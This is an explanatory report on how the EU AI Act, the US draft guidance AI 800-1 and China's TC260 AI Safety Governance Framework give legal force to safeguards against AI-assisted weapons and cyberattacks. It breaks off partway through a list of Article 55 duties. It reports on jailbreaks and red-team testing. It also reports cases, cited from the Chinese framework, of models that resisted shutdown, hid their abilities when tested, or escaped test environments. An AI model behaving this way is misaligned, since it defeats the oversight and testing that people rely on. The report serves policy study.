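# Where the law requires AI developers to guard against weapons misuse: the EU, the United States and China

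## Weapons-misuse safeguards and what gives a rule legal force

A weapons-misuse safeguard is any measure that keeps an artificial intelligence (AI) model from giving serious help with a mass-casualty weapon or a destructive cyberattack. The weapons concerned are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Developers first set out such safeguards in their own safety frameworks, which explain how they look for and limit severe risks in their models. Several companies published these frameworks from September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve. Legislators, regulators and standards committees in the European Union, the United States and China have also written texts on the subject. These texts differ widely in legal force, meaning how far a text obliges someone to act and attaches consequences if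 they do not.

### What the safeguards are

Developers first test a model for dangerous capabilities because they need the results to decide how strong the other protections should be. Testers give the model, often a version without safeguards, tasks in biology, chemistry or hacking and compare its scores with thresholds set in the developer's safety framework. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

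Scoring the tests takes judgement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% of the questions right on a test of biological-risk knowledge, based on its most frequent answer over 32 attempts. But safety training can hide what a model knows, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct. That score was 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI takes as a sign of "High" capability. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which is a newer difficulty. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic concedes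 this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and they can change which ones. GPT-6 Astra declines a broader range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Users try to get round refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model drop its rules. Newer models do not always resist jailbreaks better than older ones. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol resisted them less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and that OpenAI adjusted their refusal limits before release.

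A classifier is a separate program that scans the traffic between user and model and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. On Claude Fable, the classifiers block high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, and most biology research tasks. According to Help Net Security, a different Claude model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Classifiers also cause false alarms, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker may ask similar things. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce those alarms, while still barring virology and toxicology. A rule that required only "a classifier" would allow the settings from both before and after the cut.

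Refusal training and classifiers can fail separately. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra in October 2026 and tested it with the biological classifiers switched off. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused test requests about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request. Versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would never have seen the gap. SecureBio needed its special access to find it, about three weeks before release.

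Some developers limit who may use which version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass vetting. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refused 9.4% of the questions on a biological-risk test, compared with 29.2% for Astra. Infobae reports that OpenAI gives GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations that can show a legitimate life-sciences mission, a credible use, and control over who logs in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced a plan to open Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers first and to widen defensive use afterwards.

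The last kind of safeguard protects the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Someone who stole a copy could run the model without the developer's classifiers or identity checks and could retrain it to stop refusing. For the same reason, a developer who publishes the weights for anyone to download gives up most control over the other safeguards. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for weight security. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI encrypted its checkpoints (saved copies of a model) and isolated its internal systems more strictly. Even without the weights, a rival can train another model on the first one's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation in GPT-6.2, according to the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which cites the model's documentation.

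According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop a weapon with AI, and recommends layers of safeguards that extend beyond the model to the screening of precursor materials. This is awkward for legislators, because a law that names one safeguard may leave out the others, while naming none leaves the choice to the developer.

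### Why governments care

Much of the concern comes from system cards, the documents developers publish with a new model to report on its tests and safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot yet replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's own scale. It states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

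These are the companies' own assessments, and they may overstate or understate the danger. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's chemical and biological finding, recommends independent risk assessments. Some evidence suggests less danger. A 2025 laboratory trial did not find that language models made novices more able, and SecureBio and RAND, who reviewed the participants' transcripts, found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. But the trial used 2025 models, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026. Trained people have also shown interest in such uses. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The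 British government has put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, Hindustan Times reports.

### Duty, standard, route to compliance, sanction

When people call a safeguard "required", they often mean one of several things. A duty is a legal obligation. A standard is a technical description of how to do something properly, and doesn't by itself oblige anyone to follow it. A route to compliance is a way to show the authorities that one has fulfilled a duty. A sanction is the legal consequence of failing to fulfil a duty.

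The EU's rules on labelling AI-generated content do not concern weapons, but they show how a legal duty, a voluntary code and a sanction work together. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, has required companies to label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks in synthetic content. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on the subject, which gives them a documented way to demonstrate compliance, as Help Net Security explains in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies that do not sign have the same duty and must prove compliance by other means. The fine for breaching the duty is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

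The law sometimes encourages companies to follow a recognised standard by granting a presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who meets the standard is treated as compliant until someone proves otherwise. The standard remains optional, but a company that ignores it has to make its own case that it complies.

### Six questions to put to any text

Six questions bring out how much legal force a text has over weapons-misuse safeguards.

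1. Is there a duty? The verb often gives the answer. California's Senate Bill 53, a state statute on the most capable models, provides that a large developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has "Signatories will" in the same place, as the excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* show. The statute addresses every developer within its scope, the Code only those who signed.

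2. Does the text set out what the developer must do? An obligation to "manage serious risks" leaves almost everything open. An obligation to test for named capabilities before release, and to block named kinds of request, gives an inspector something to check. Detail ages quickly, however, and a precise rule on classifiers from 2024 would probably fit the models of 2026 badly.

3. Must anyone approve or receive the safety assessment before release? An authority with a power of approval can keep a model off the market. An authority that merely receives the assessment knows about the risk but needs some other power to act on it. In China the question turns on filing, the procedure in which a provider submits its algorithm or generative AI service, with a safety assessment, to the regulator. Elsewhere a developer may only have to keep the assessment and hand it over on request.

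4. Who is covered? Legislators draw the circle by the computing power that went into training, by the company's revenue, or by whether the public can use the service. Each line leaves somebody out. A rule that applies on public release does not reach a model that a company runs only for its own staff, and a revenue threshold can exempt a small laboratory with a very capable model.

5. What is the penalty? It may be a fine, an order to correct or withdraw the model, or liability towards people who suffer harm. The ceiling matters as much as the type, since a fixed sum that would ruin a start-up can be trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

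6. Is it likely to be imposed? A penalty on paper deters little if the authority's powers have not yet begun, if it has no staff able to test a model, or if it has never used the penalty. This is the hardest question to answer from a text, and the enforcement record is the better evidence.

A law may impose a strict duty but only a negligible penalty for breaching it. An agency may also have wide powers to enforce a duty that is too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

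### From statute to pledge

The table ranks the usual kinds of text by the force they have on their own, from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | What follows if a developer ignores it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, with regulations under it | A legislature, or an authority that it has empowered | The penalties in the statute or regulation | EU AI Act; California's Senate Bill 53 |
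| Mandatory standard | A standards body, with the state's authority behind it | Penalties under the law that makes the standard compulsory | Chinese national standards with the prefix GB |
| Recommended standard | A standards body | Nothing directly | Chinese national standards with the prefix GB/T |
| Code of practice | Usually experts and industry, under a public authority | Nothing directly, but the developer must show compliance in another way | The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
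| Guidance | A public agency | Nothing | AI 800-1, a US draft on managing misuse risk |
| Political pledge | Governments or companies, often at a summit | Criticism | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of Seoul, 2024 |

A text can gain legal force without any change to its wording. For example, the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, which covers household wiring in the United States, but cannot force anyone to follow it. Once a state or city adopts the Code into law, an electrician there who departs from it breaks the law, and an inspector can refuse to pass the house. A builder who promises in a contract to follow the Code is likewise bound to the client to do so, even where no statute mentions it.

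The same can happen with texts on AI. A regulator may ask applicants to show that they meet a recommended standard, or a government buyer may write guidance into a purchase contract. A company's own document can also serve under several laws at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California's statute requires and the public summary of a safety plan under the EU Code. The legal force of a sentence in it depends on which law refers to it, and where.

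### The public bodies

The central body in the EU is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The most capable of these models fall under additional rules on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. The Commission counts CBRN incidents and offensive cyber operations among the risks that their providers must address. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security. National authorities deal with other AI systems in their own countries, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's institutions.

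The United States divides the work among several bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST publishes guidance, including the draft AI 800-1, but cannot fine developers for disregarding it. The Federal Trade Commission has enforcement powers, but its general remit is unfair and deceptive business practices, not weapons. States pass their own statutes, which their attorneys general usually enforce, but Congress can displace those statutes with a federal law on the same subject, which is known as pre-emption.

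China's main regulator for these services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which runs the filing of algorithms and generative AI services and often issues rules jointly with other ministries. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, provides technical detail but does not impose penalties. It drafts AI safety standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework, a broader document on risks and how to handle them. Its draft standards become national standards once the state's standards authorities approve them. The prefix GB means that compliance is formally mandatory, while GB/T means that it is only recommended.

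## Guidance that binds nobody in the United States and China

Two official texts describe safeguards against weapons misuse in detail but do not require anyone to adopt them. In the United States, NIST's draft AI 800-1 recommends twenty practices to developers of powerful models. In China, TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Guidance can still gain legal effect long after publication if a buyer copies it into a contract, a court consults it, a legislature refers to it or a standards committee builds on it.

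### What AI 800-1 recommends

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public draft of AI 800-1, and its first sentence calls its contents "voluntary guidelines". The institute, now CAISI, took the term "dual-use foundation model" from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The term covers large general models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples include helping non-experts obtain CBRN weapons and enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model stays within the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, because otherwise a developer could leave the scope of the guidance by claiming to have followed it.

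The draft has seven objectives, each with practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and a list of records that would document the work. The first objective is to identify the risk before training begins. The developer looks at "proxy models" (models already in use with similar abilities) and forecasts what the new one will be able to do. It then writes threat profiles, each of which names a possible attacker, the sequence of tasks that would lead from that attacker to the harm, and the tasks the model would help with. For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

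Only marginal risk counts in this estimate, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. Suppose novices with a search engine solve half the problems in a laboratory exercise, and novices with the model solve slightly more than half. The model then adds little risk, even if its answers, read on their own, alarm an expert. Measuring risk this way keeps developers from blocking ordinary science because it resembles something dangerous. Its weakness is that the institute counts existing models among the tools attackers already have. Each release therefore raises the next developer's baseline, and several small increases in risk could add up to a large one that appears in nobody's assessment.

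Under the second objective, the developer decides in advance which safeguards each expected capability will need and reserves time and staff for them. The third concerns theft of the model's weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends protecting them against insiders as well as outside hackers, for instance by requiring two people to act together to access them. Its most demanding recommendation covers models that are safe only as long as they stay secret. If the developer of such a model learns that the risk of theft has grown, it should adjust or halt further development until the risk is under control.

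The fourth objective is testing. Developers should try to get the best performance out of the model by changing prompts, adding tools or retraining it, because an attacker would do the same. They can begin with cheap automated tests, which are good for showing that a model lacks a capability, and move on to expensive ones if doubt remains. A red team, a group hired to attack the system, then tries to bypass the safeguards. The team should know at least as much about the model as a real attacker could find out. If it has less time or money than such an attacker, the developer should make its task easier. The institute also suggests testing the model with and without its safeguards. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra followed the same logic.

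The fifth objective, mitigation before release, covers most of the safeguards developers now use: refusal training, classifiers, restricted access for trusted users and release in stages. The draft also lists measures that limit the knowledge a model contains. A developer can filter biological sequence data out of the training material, or apply "machine unlearning", which alters a trained model to remove particular knowledge. The institute advises developers to collect evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it, and to consider a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after release. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer should decide whether to change or delay the release.

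The sixth objective covers the period after release and calls for monitoring, a plan for incidents, and rewards for people who report flaws. It also calls for a safe harbour for outside researchers, meaning that the developer promises not to sue them or close their accounts if they test its models in good faith. The seventh objective calls for regular public reports on the developer's methods and results, with as much detail as it can give without making the safeguards useless.

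An appendix applies all this to chemical and biological weapons. It divides non-state attackers into organised violent groups with some money, individuals with advanced scientific training, and lone actors or small groups with little money or training. A developer should ask how much expertise, time, material and skill with AI each group has. The scenarios include the release of a known agent that could start an epidemic, the release of a known non-transmissible agent over a crowded place, and the design of a new or enhanced agent. The appendix also divides the work between companies and the state, because developers can measure a model's capabilities, while government agencies know more about who might want to misuse it and how earlier attempts went.

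For cyber misuse, the draft gives examples of measurement that range from artificial exercises to tests on real systems. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model tries to break into a prepared computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The result is useful for comparing two models but is weaker evidence of the damage either could do outside the exercise. An authorised attempt to break into a real system resembles a real attack much more closely. The institute notes that the same skill can call for more than one threat profile, since a criminal gang and a foreign state would use automated discovery of software flaws differently.

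A developer could turn much of this into a checklist, and an inspector could check the records, but parts of the text would be hard to enforce. The objectives set no numerical threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Risks must be "adequately" managed and safeguards "proportionate", judged against the organisation's own tolerance for risk. Many recommendations begin with "consider", and organisations may meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate". The institute had reason to be cautious because, as it acknowledges, methods for judging safeguards are immature and jailbreaks often defeat refusal training.

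### From the first draft to the close of comments

The institute published its first draft in July 2024 and received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. It published the second draft on 15 January 2025. The accompanying notice, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists the changes. The institute added the appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, explained marginal risk more fully, adapted the text for developers who publish their weights, and added advice for other businesses, such as cloud providers and app stores. Comments closed on 15 March 2025. The notice set no date for a final version.

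Five days after the second draft appeared, President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110. Executive Order 14179 then required officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. In June 2025 the institute became CAISI, according to the *AI Governance Handbook*. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan setting out the administration's priorities.

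These events are on record, but that they delayed AI 800-1 is an inference. The most plausible cause is the revocation of the order, which had instructed the Commerce Department to produce guidelines for testing dual-use models. The draft relies on the order from its first sentence and borrows its central definition, so a final version would have needed a different basis. Yet on 4 February 2025, two weeks after the revocation, NIST updated its notice and still invited comments until the middle of March. The draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act, which the president could not revoke by order, so NIST still had the power to write the guidance after it lost the instruction to do so.

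The subject of AI 800-1 remained a federal priority after the change of government, although the document itself fared worse. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute, it dropped the word "safety" and criticised earlier regulation, but it told the new centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Guidelines and best practices stayed on the centre's list of tasks, and the Action Plan gave it the lead in evaluating advanced models for national security risks. A change of priorities therefore only partly explains the document's fate. The new leadership may have preferred testing models to telling developers how to manage them, but this is a guess.

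### CAISI and testing by agreement

CAISI signed its first testing agreements, memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. These gave it access to major new models before and after public release and provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. In June 2025, the Commerce Department kept this arrangement and instructed CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations.

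A company might agree because its own testers may not know which steps in making a weapon have defeated real attackers, and the people who do know may be unable to tell them (see the chemical and biological appendix). A government centre can work with agencies that hold classified information and build a test from it. The company learns something about its model that it could not easily have discovered alone, and may be warned while it can still change the safeguards.

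An agreement to provide access binds a developer, at most, to what it has signed, and a company that signs nothing has no duty to submit its model. If a developer refuses, CAISI cannot insist on an evaluation, as the EU's AI Office can, and it cannot forbid a release. A developer that wants good relations with Washington may still find a request from CAISI difficult to refuse, especially if it also hopes to sell to the government. But that pressure comes from the company's own interests and could disappear when they change.

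### China's framework in three versions

TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024, to promote "consensus and coordinated efforts" among governments, companies, researchers and others. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It keeps the earlier structure, refines the classification of risks and adds principles for grading them, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week.

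Version 1.0 already covered weapons, under the heading of dual-use technology. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also warned of cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically. The passage closely resembles the definition in Executive Order 14110, which also mentions non-experts and the automatic discovery of flaws. The resemblance does not prove borrowing, but the two governments evidently shared these concerns.

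In version 2.0, TC260 explained more about how AI could lead to a loss of control over "knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons", China Daily reports. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may contain basic knowledge about such weapons. Some also connect a model to a search tool that retrieves documents while it answers (retrieval-augmented generation). Filtering the training data would then remove only part of the problem, because the model could still look up the missing information. TC260 feared that extremists or terrorists would use these abilities to make weapons and undermine existing arms control systems.

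Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern in version 2.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* about the abuse of open-source models. The subject is delicate in China, where developers often publish their models' weights. In version 3.0 (2026), the committee criticizes both closed and open release. It says that developers of closed models design the safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly check, while users of open models can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy afterwards.

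Version 3.0 also has a section on cyberattacks. TC260 warns that an attacker can now direct a complicated attack in ordinary language, and may even build autonomous cyber weapons and spread them. Defences that rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks may fail, because an AI system can change its tactics. The committee also warns that, even without a malicious user, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) may break rules while pursuing a legitimate goal and attack a computer system it was never told to attack.

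The treatment of loss of control has changed more visibly from one version to the next. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, TC260 wrote in 2024 that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. In 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence before any of this happens, and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Version 3.0, in 2026, describes reported cases of models that kept working after an order to shut down, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of test environments into real outside systems. Its preface also raises the possibility that AI could improve itself faster than people can foresee or control.

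These later passages matter for weapons misuse because they cast doubt on an assumption behind many safeguards, that the threat is a person with bad intentions. Refusals and identity checks stop such a person but do little about a model that uses hacking tools on its own initiative while doing permitted work. A model that deliberately performs badly in tests also makes the scores on which developers base their safeguards less reliable.

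### The legal status of version 3.0

The cover of version 3.0 has no GB or GB/T number, so the Framework ranks below even a recommended national standard. According to the state news agency's announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 prepared the text under the CAC's guidance to promote agreement on AI safety and improve the ability to prevent and respond to risks. The preface gives a similar purpose, and neither aim requires a company to do anything.

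The Chinese Foreign Ministry also described the document as making recommendations. On 15 September 2026 a journalist asked its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, how China assessed the danger that people would use AI to make biological weapons. According to 第一财经's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), he pointed to version 3.0, published the day before, and said that it made recommendations on technical measures and governance. ETV Bharat's English report of the same statement, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), also uses the word "recommendations". The document he cited binds nobody, though he also spoke more generally of China's efforts to improve its laws and regulations.

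Press reports can make the Framework look stronger than it is. The Straits Times names the CAC as the publisher of version 2.0, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version 3.0 to the Chinese government. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, marks the first version as "enacted". Here "enacted" means that the document is finished rather than proposed, but a reader could easily take the Framework for a statute.

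Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps its influence over AI policy through TC260's annual updates. A Chinese developer needs the CAC's cooperation in other matters, especially when it files a service, so it still has good reason to read a document that the CAC guided, and it may follow the recommendations to avoid trouble later. An American company risks less by ignoring AI 800-1, since NIST does not license its products.

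### Purchase contracts

The Defense Department has already made another NIST publication binding on its suppliers. SP 800-171 explains how to protect sensitive government information on a contractor's computers, and the department's purchasing rules require a contract clause that obliges suppliers to implement it. A supplier that lies about following it risks a claim for fraud as well as for breach of contract.

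An agency that buys access to an AI model could use AI 800-1 in the same way. It might require the supplier to write threat profiles, have a red team attack the safeguards and hand over the results. For each practice, the draft lists records that the agency could request. But the agency would have to rewrite many recommendations as firm commitments, because a company can satisfy a clause that obliges it to "consider" a measure simply by considering it. The agency would also have to choose a version of the draft, and a draft that invites further comments is a poor basis for a contract of several years.

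It is unclear whether a buyer has taken this step with either text, partly because so many contracts never become public. In China, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), wants industry bodies to collect examples of good AI safety governance as a reference for client organisations. A client could make following such an example a condition of purchase. But Tang was describing a plan for sharing experience, and a reference collection has no more force than the Framework itself until somebody signs a contract that mentions it.

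Contracts are also limited as a protection against weapons misuse because they bind only companies that sell to a particular buyer, and often only for the product that buyer receives. A ministry could obtain a carefully tested version of a model while the public version stayed the same.

### Negligence suits

In an American negligence suit, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts often admit voluntary safety standards as evidence of what reasonable care involves, but whether the defendant followed them does not by itself decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. No statute required radios, and most tug owners did not supply them. The court still held these owners liable because the precaution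 was cheap and the danger obvious.

Someone harmed in an attack could use AI 800-1 to make the same kind of argument. If a developer released a model without trying to break its safeguards, the claimant could point out that a federal agency had recommended such testing in 2025, explained how to do it and listed the records to keep. Not having those records would then look bad in court. The guidance might also help a careful developer, which could show that it had done everything the government's experts suggested.

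The developer could answer that AI 800-1 is a draft, in which the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote that some practices "may not be appropriate for all contexts". Causation would be even harder for the claimant to prove, because a criminal chose to carry out the attack and the model was one of many things he used. The institute also observes that such harm usually requires a chain of tasks, with AI helping in only some of them, and that controls on physical materials may matter more. The developer could also make the marginal-risk argument that the attacker would have found the same help in a rival's product.

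Chinese tort law also generally depends on fault, so a judge could consult the Framework when deciding what a careful developer would have done. Its list of risks would help to show that a danger was foreseeable. It would be less useful for showing that a company had neglected a specific precaution, unless the relevant recommendation was concrete enough to follow. It is unclear whether any litigant has yet tried this argument with either document. The argument also helps only after someone has been harmed, which is a serious drawback when the harm might be an epidemic.

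### Citation in a later law

AI 800-1 nearly became part of binding rules under Executive Order 14110, which led to its creation. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing dual-use models, including the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Companies would still have been free to disregard NIST's general advice on managing risk, but the guidance would have affected what they had to test and report. The president revoked the order, including its reference to NIST's guidance, while the relevant guidance was still a draft.

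California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. AI 800-1, a draft by a public agency, does not fit any of those categories well. A company could cite it to show good faith, but the statute does not name it. Even if a document clearly qualified, a developer would only have to describe its approach, and could comply by explaining why it had adopted only part of the document.

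Texas went further with a different NIST publication. Its AI statute, in force since 1 January 2026, can protect a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile. The profile is also voluntary, and remains so under the statute, but a company that neglects it may lose a defence. The statute also accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks for managing AI risk, so a lawyer could try to argue that AI 800-1 qualifies, which would be easier with a final version than with a draft.

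A senior Chinese Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, said in August 2026 that the country was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reports. Such a law could adopt the Framework's system for grading risks, either by referring to it or by copying it without naming the source. A reference would let TC260 change the duty later by revising the Framework, without a new vote, whereas copying would fix the version that legislators had before them.

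### A template for later standards

The Framework is best placed on the fourth route, because the committee that writes it also drafts China's cybersecurity standards. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 a "standards roadmap". *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, describes a sequence from the Framework to national standards, then to rules for particular industries, and finally to the way companies grade their own risks. If that is right, a recommendation that binds nobody in September may, a year or two later, become a standard that the regulator expects developers to meet.

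The chronology is less tidy than this account suggests. China had already published GB/Z 185-2026, a national guidance document on the identity of AI agents, before version 3.0 appeared, as OhmyNews notes. Version 3.0 then made agent identity part of a wider plan for managing agents from creation to retirement. GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard for generative AI services, came out after version 1.0 but developed from a TC260 document of February 2024, which predates the Framework. The standards and the Framework evidently draw on the same people and work, and a standard published after a version of the Framework need not derive from it.

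Chinese experts say further standards are still to come. Tang Ning said that bringing users and security companies together could produce group standards, and even industry and national ones. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, said that China still lacked regular professional testing of safety guardrails, the protections meant to keep a model from harmful behaviour. A standard for such tests would matter for weapons misuse because a company can easily claim that its model refuses dangerous requests, and inspectors need an agreed way to check.

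AI 800-1 could also serve as a template, but its influence is difficult to isolate. Several developers had published safety frameworks before the first draft appeared, and the institute drew on methods already in use. It also recommended that companies align their reports with earlier pledges, including those made at Seoul. A later document that calls for red-teaming and staged release may have taken these ideas from AI 800-1, a company's own framework or common practice. To show that the document drew on AI 800-1, one would need an acknowledgement from its drafters or a distinctive shared feature, such as the same structure of threat profiles and records.

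The clearest way for parts of the Chinese text to become binding is through rules on AI agents. China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, and version 3.0 of the text contains an appendix on managing the same risks. If the drafters adopt parts of that appendix, recommendations from September 2026 will become binding. The two projects are probably connected, since they cover the same subject, but no connection has been documented yet. The standard would deal first with agents that exceed their permissions or escape control, which could include agents that carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. It might not require developers to keep chatbots from explaining how to make a biological weapon.

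## A binding duty with a voluntary route to compliance in the EU

AI 800-1 and TC260's Framework describe safeguards at length but don't oblige anyone to adopt them. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, though it contains little on how they should do it. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which developers are free to sign or not. Developers who don't sign are still bound by the Act, but the regime is less exacting than the Act alone may suggest.

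The Act's current text dates from 27 July 2026, when an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus came into force three days after its publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that includes software for sorting job applicants. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the amendments marked, shows only one change to the chapter on general-purpose models, in Article 56 on codes of practice.

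### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if appropriate technical tools, such as benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, an advisory body of 60 independent experts.

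Judging capabilities model by model takes time, so the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on decimal numbers. A chip that performs 10^15 of them a second would need about 317 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days. The European Commission counts a language model as general-purpose from 10^23 operations, a hundredth of that threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

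A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so this duty can easily arise before training ends. In its notification, the provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

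Computing power is a rough measure of danger, and rougher for biology than for most subjects. If a developer filtered pathogen data out of a very large training run, the model could exceed the threshold despite having little knowledge of virology. A much smaller model trained heavily on biology could stay below it. The Commission can designate the smaller model only if it learns of the problem and the model is general-purpose. A program that only designs proteins probably falls outside the chapter. Models below the threshold can also become more capable as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computation. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, and the Commission's page describes it as "currently under review".

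### What Article 55 demands

Providers of these models have four duties under Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the consolidated text of July 2026.

1. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes documented adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
2. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether these stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
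3. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures.
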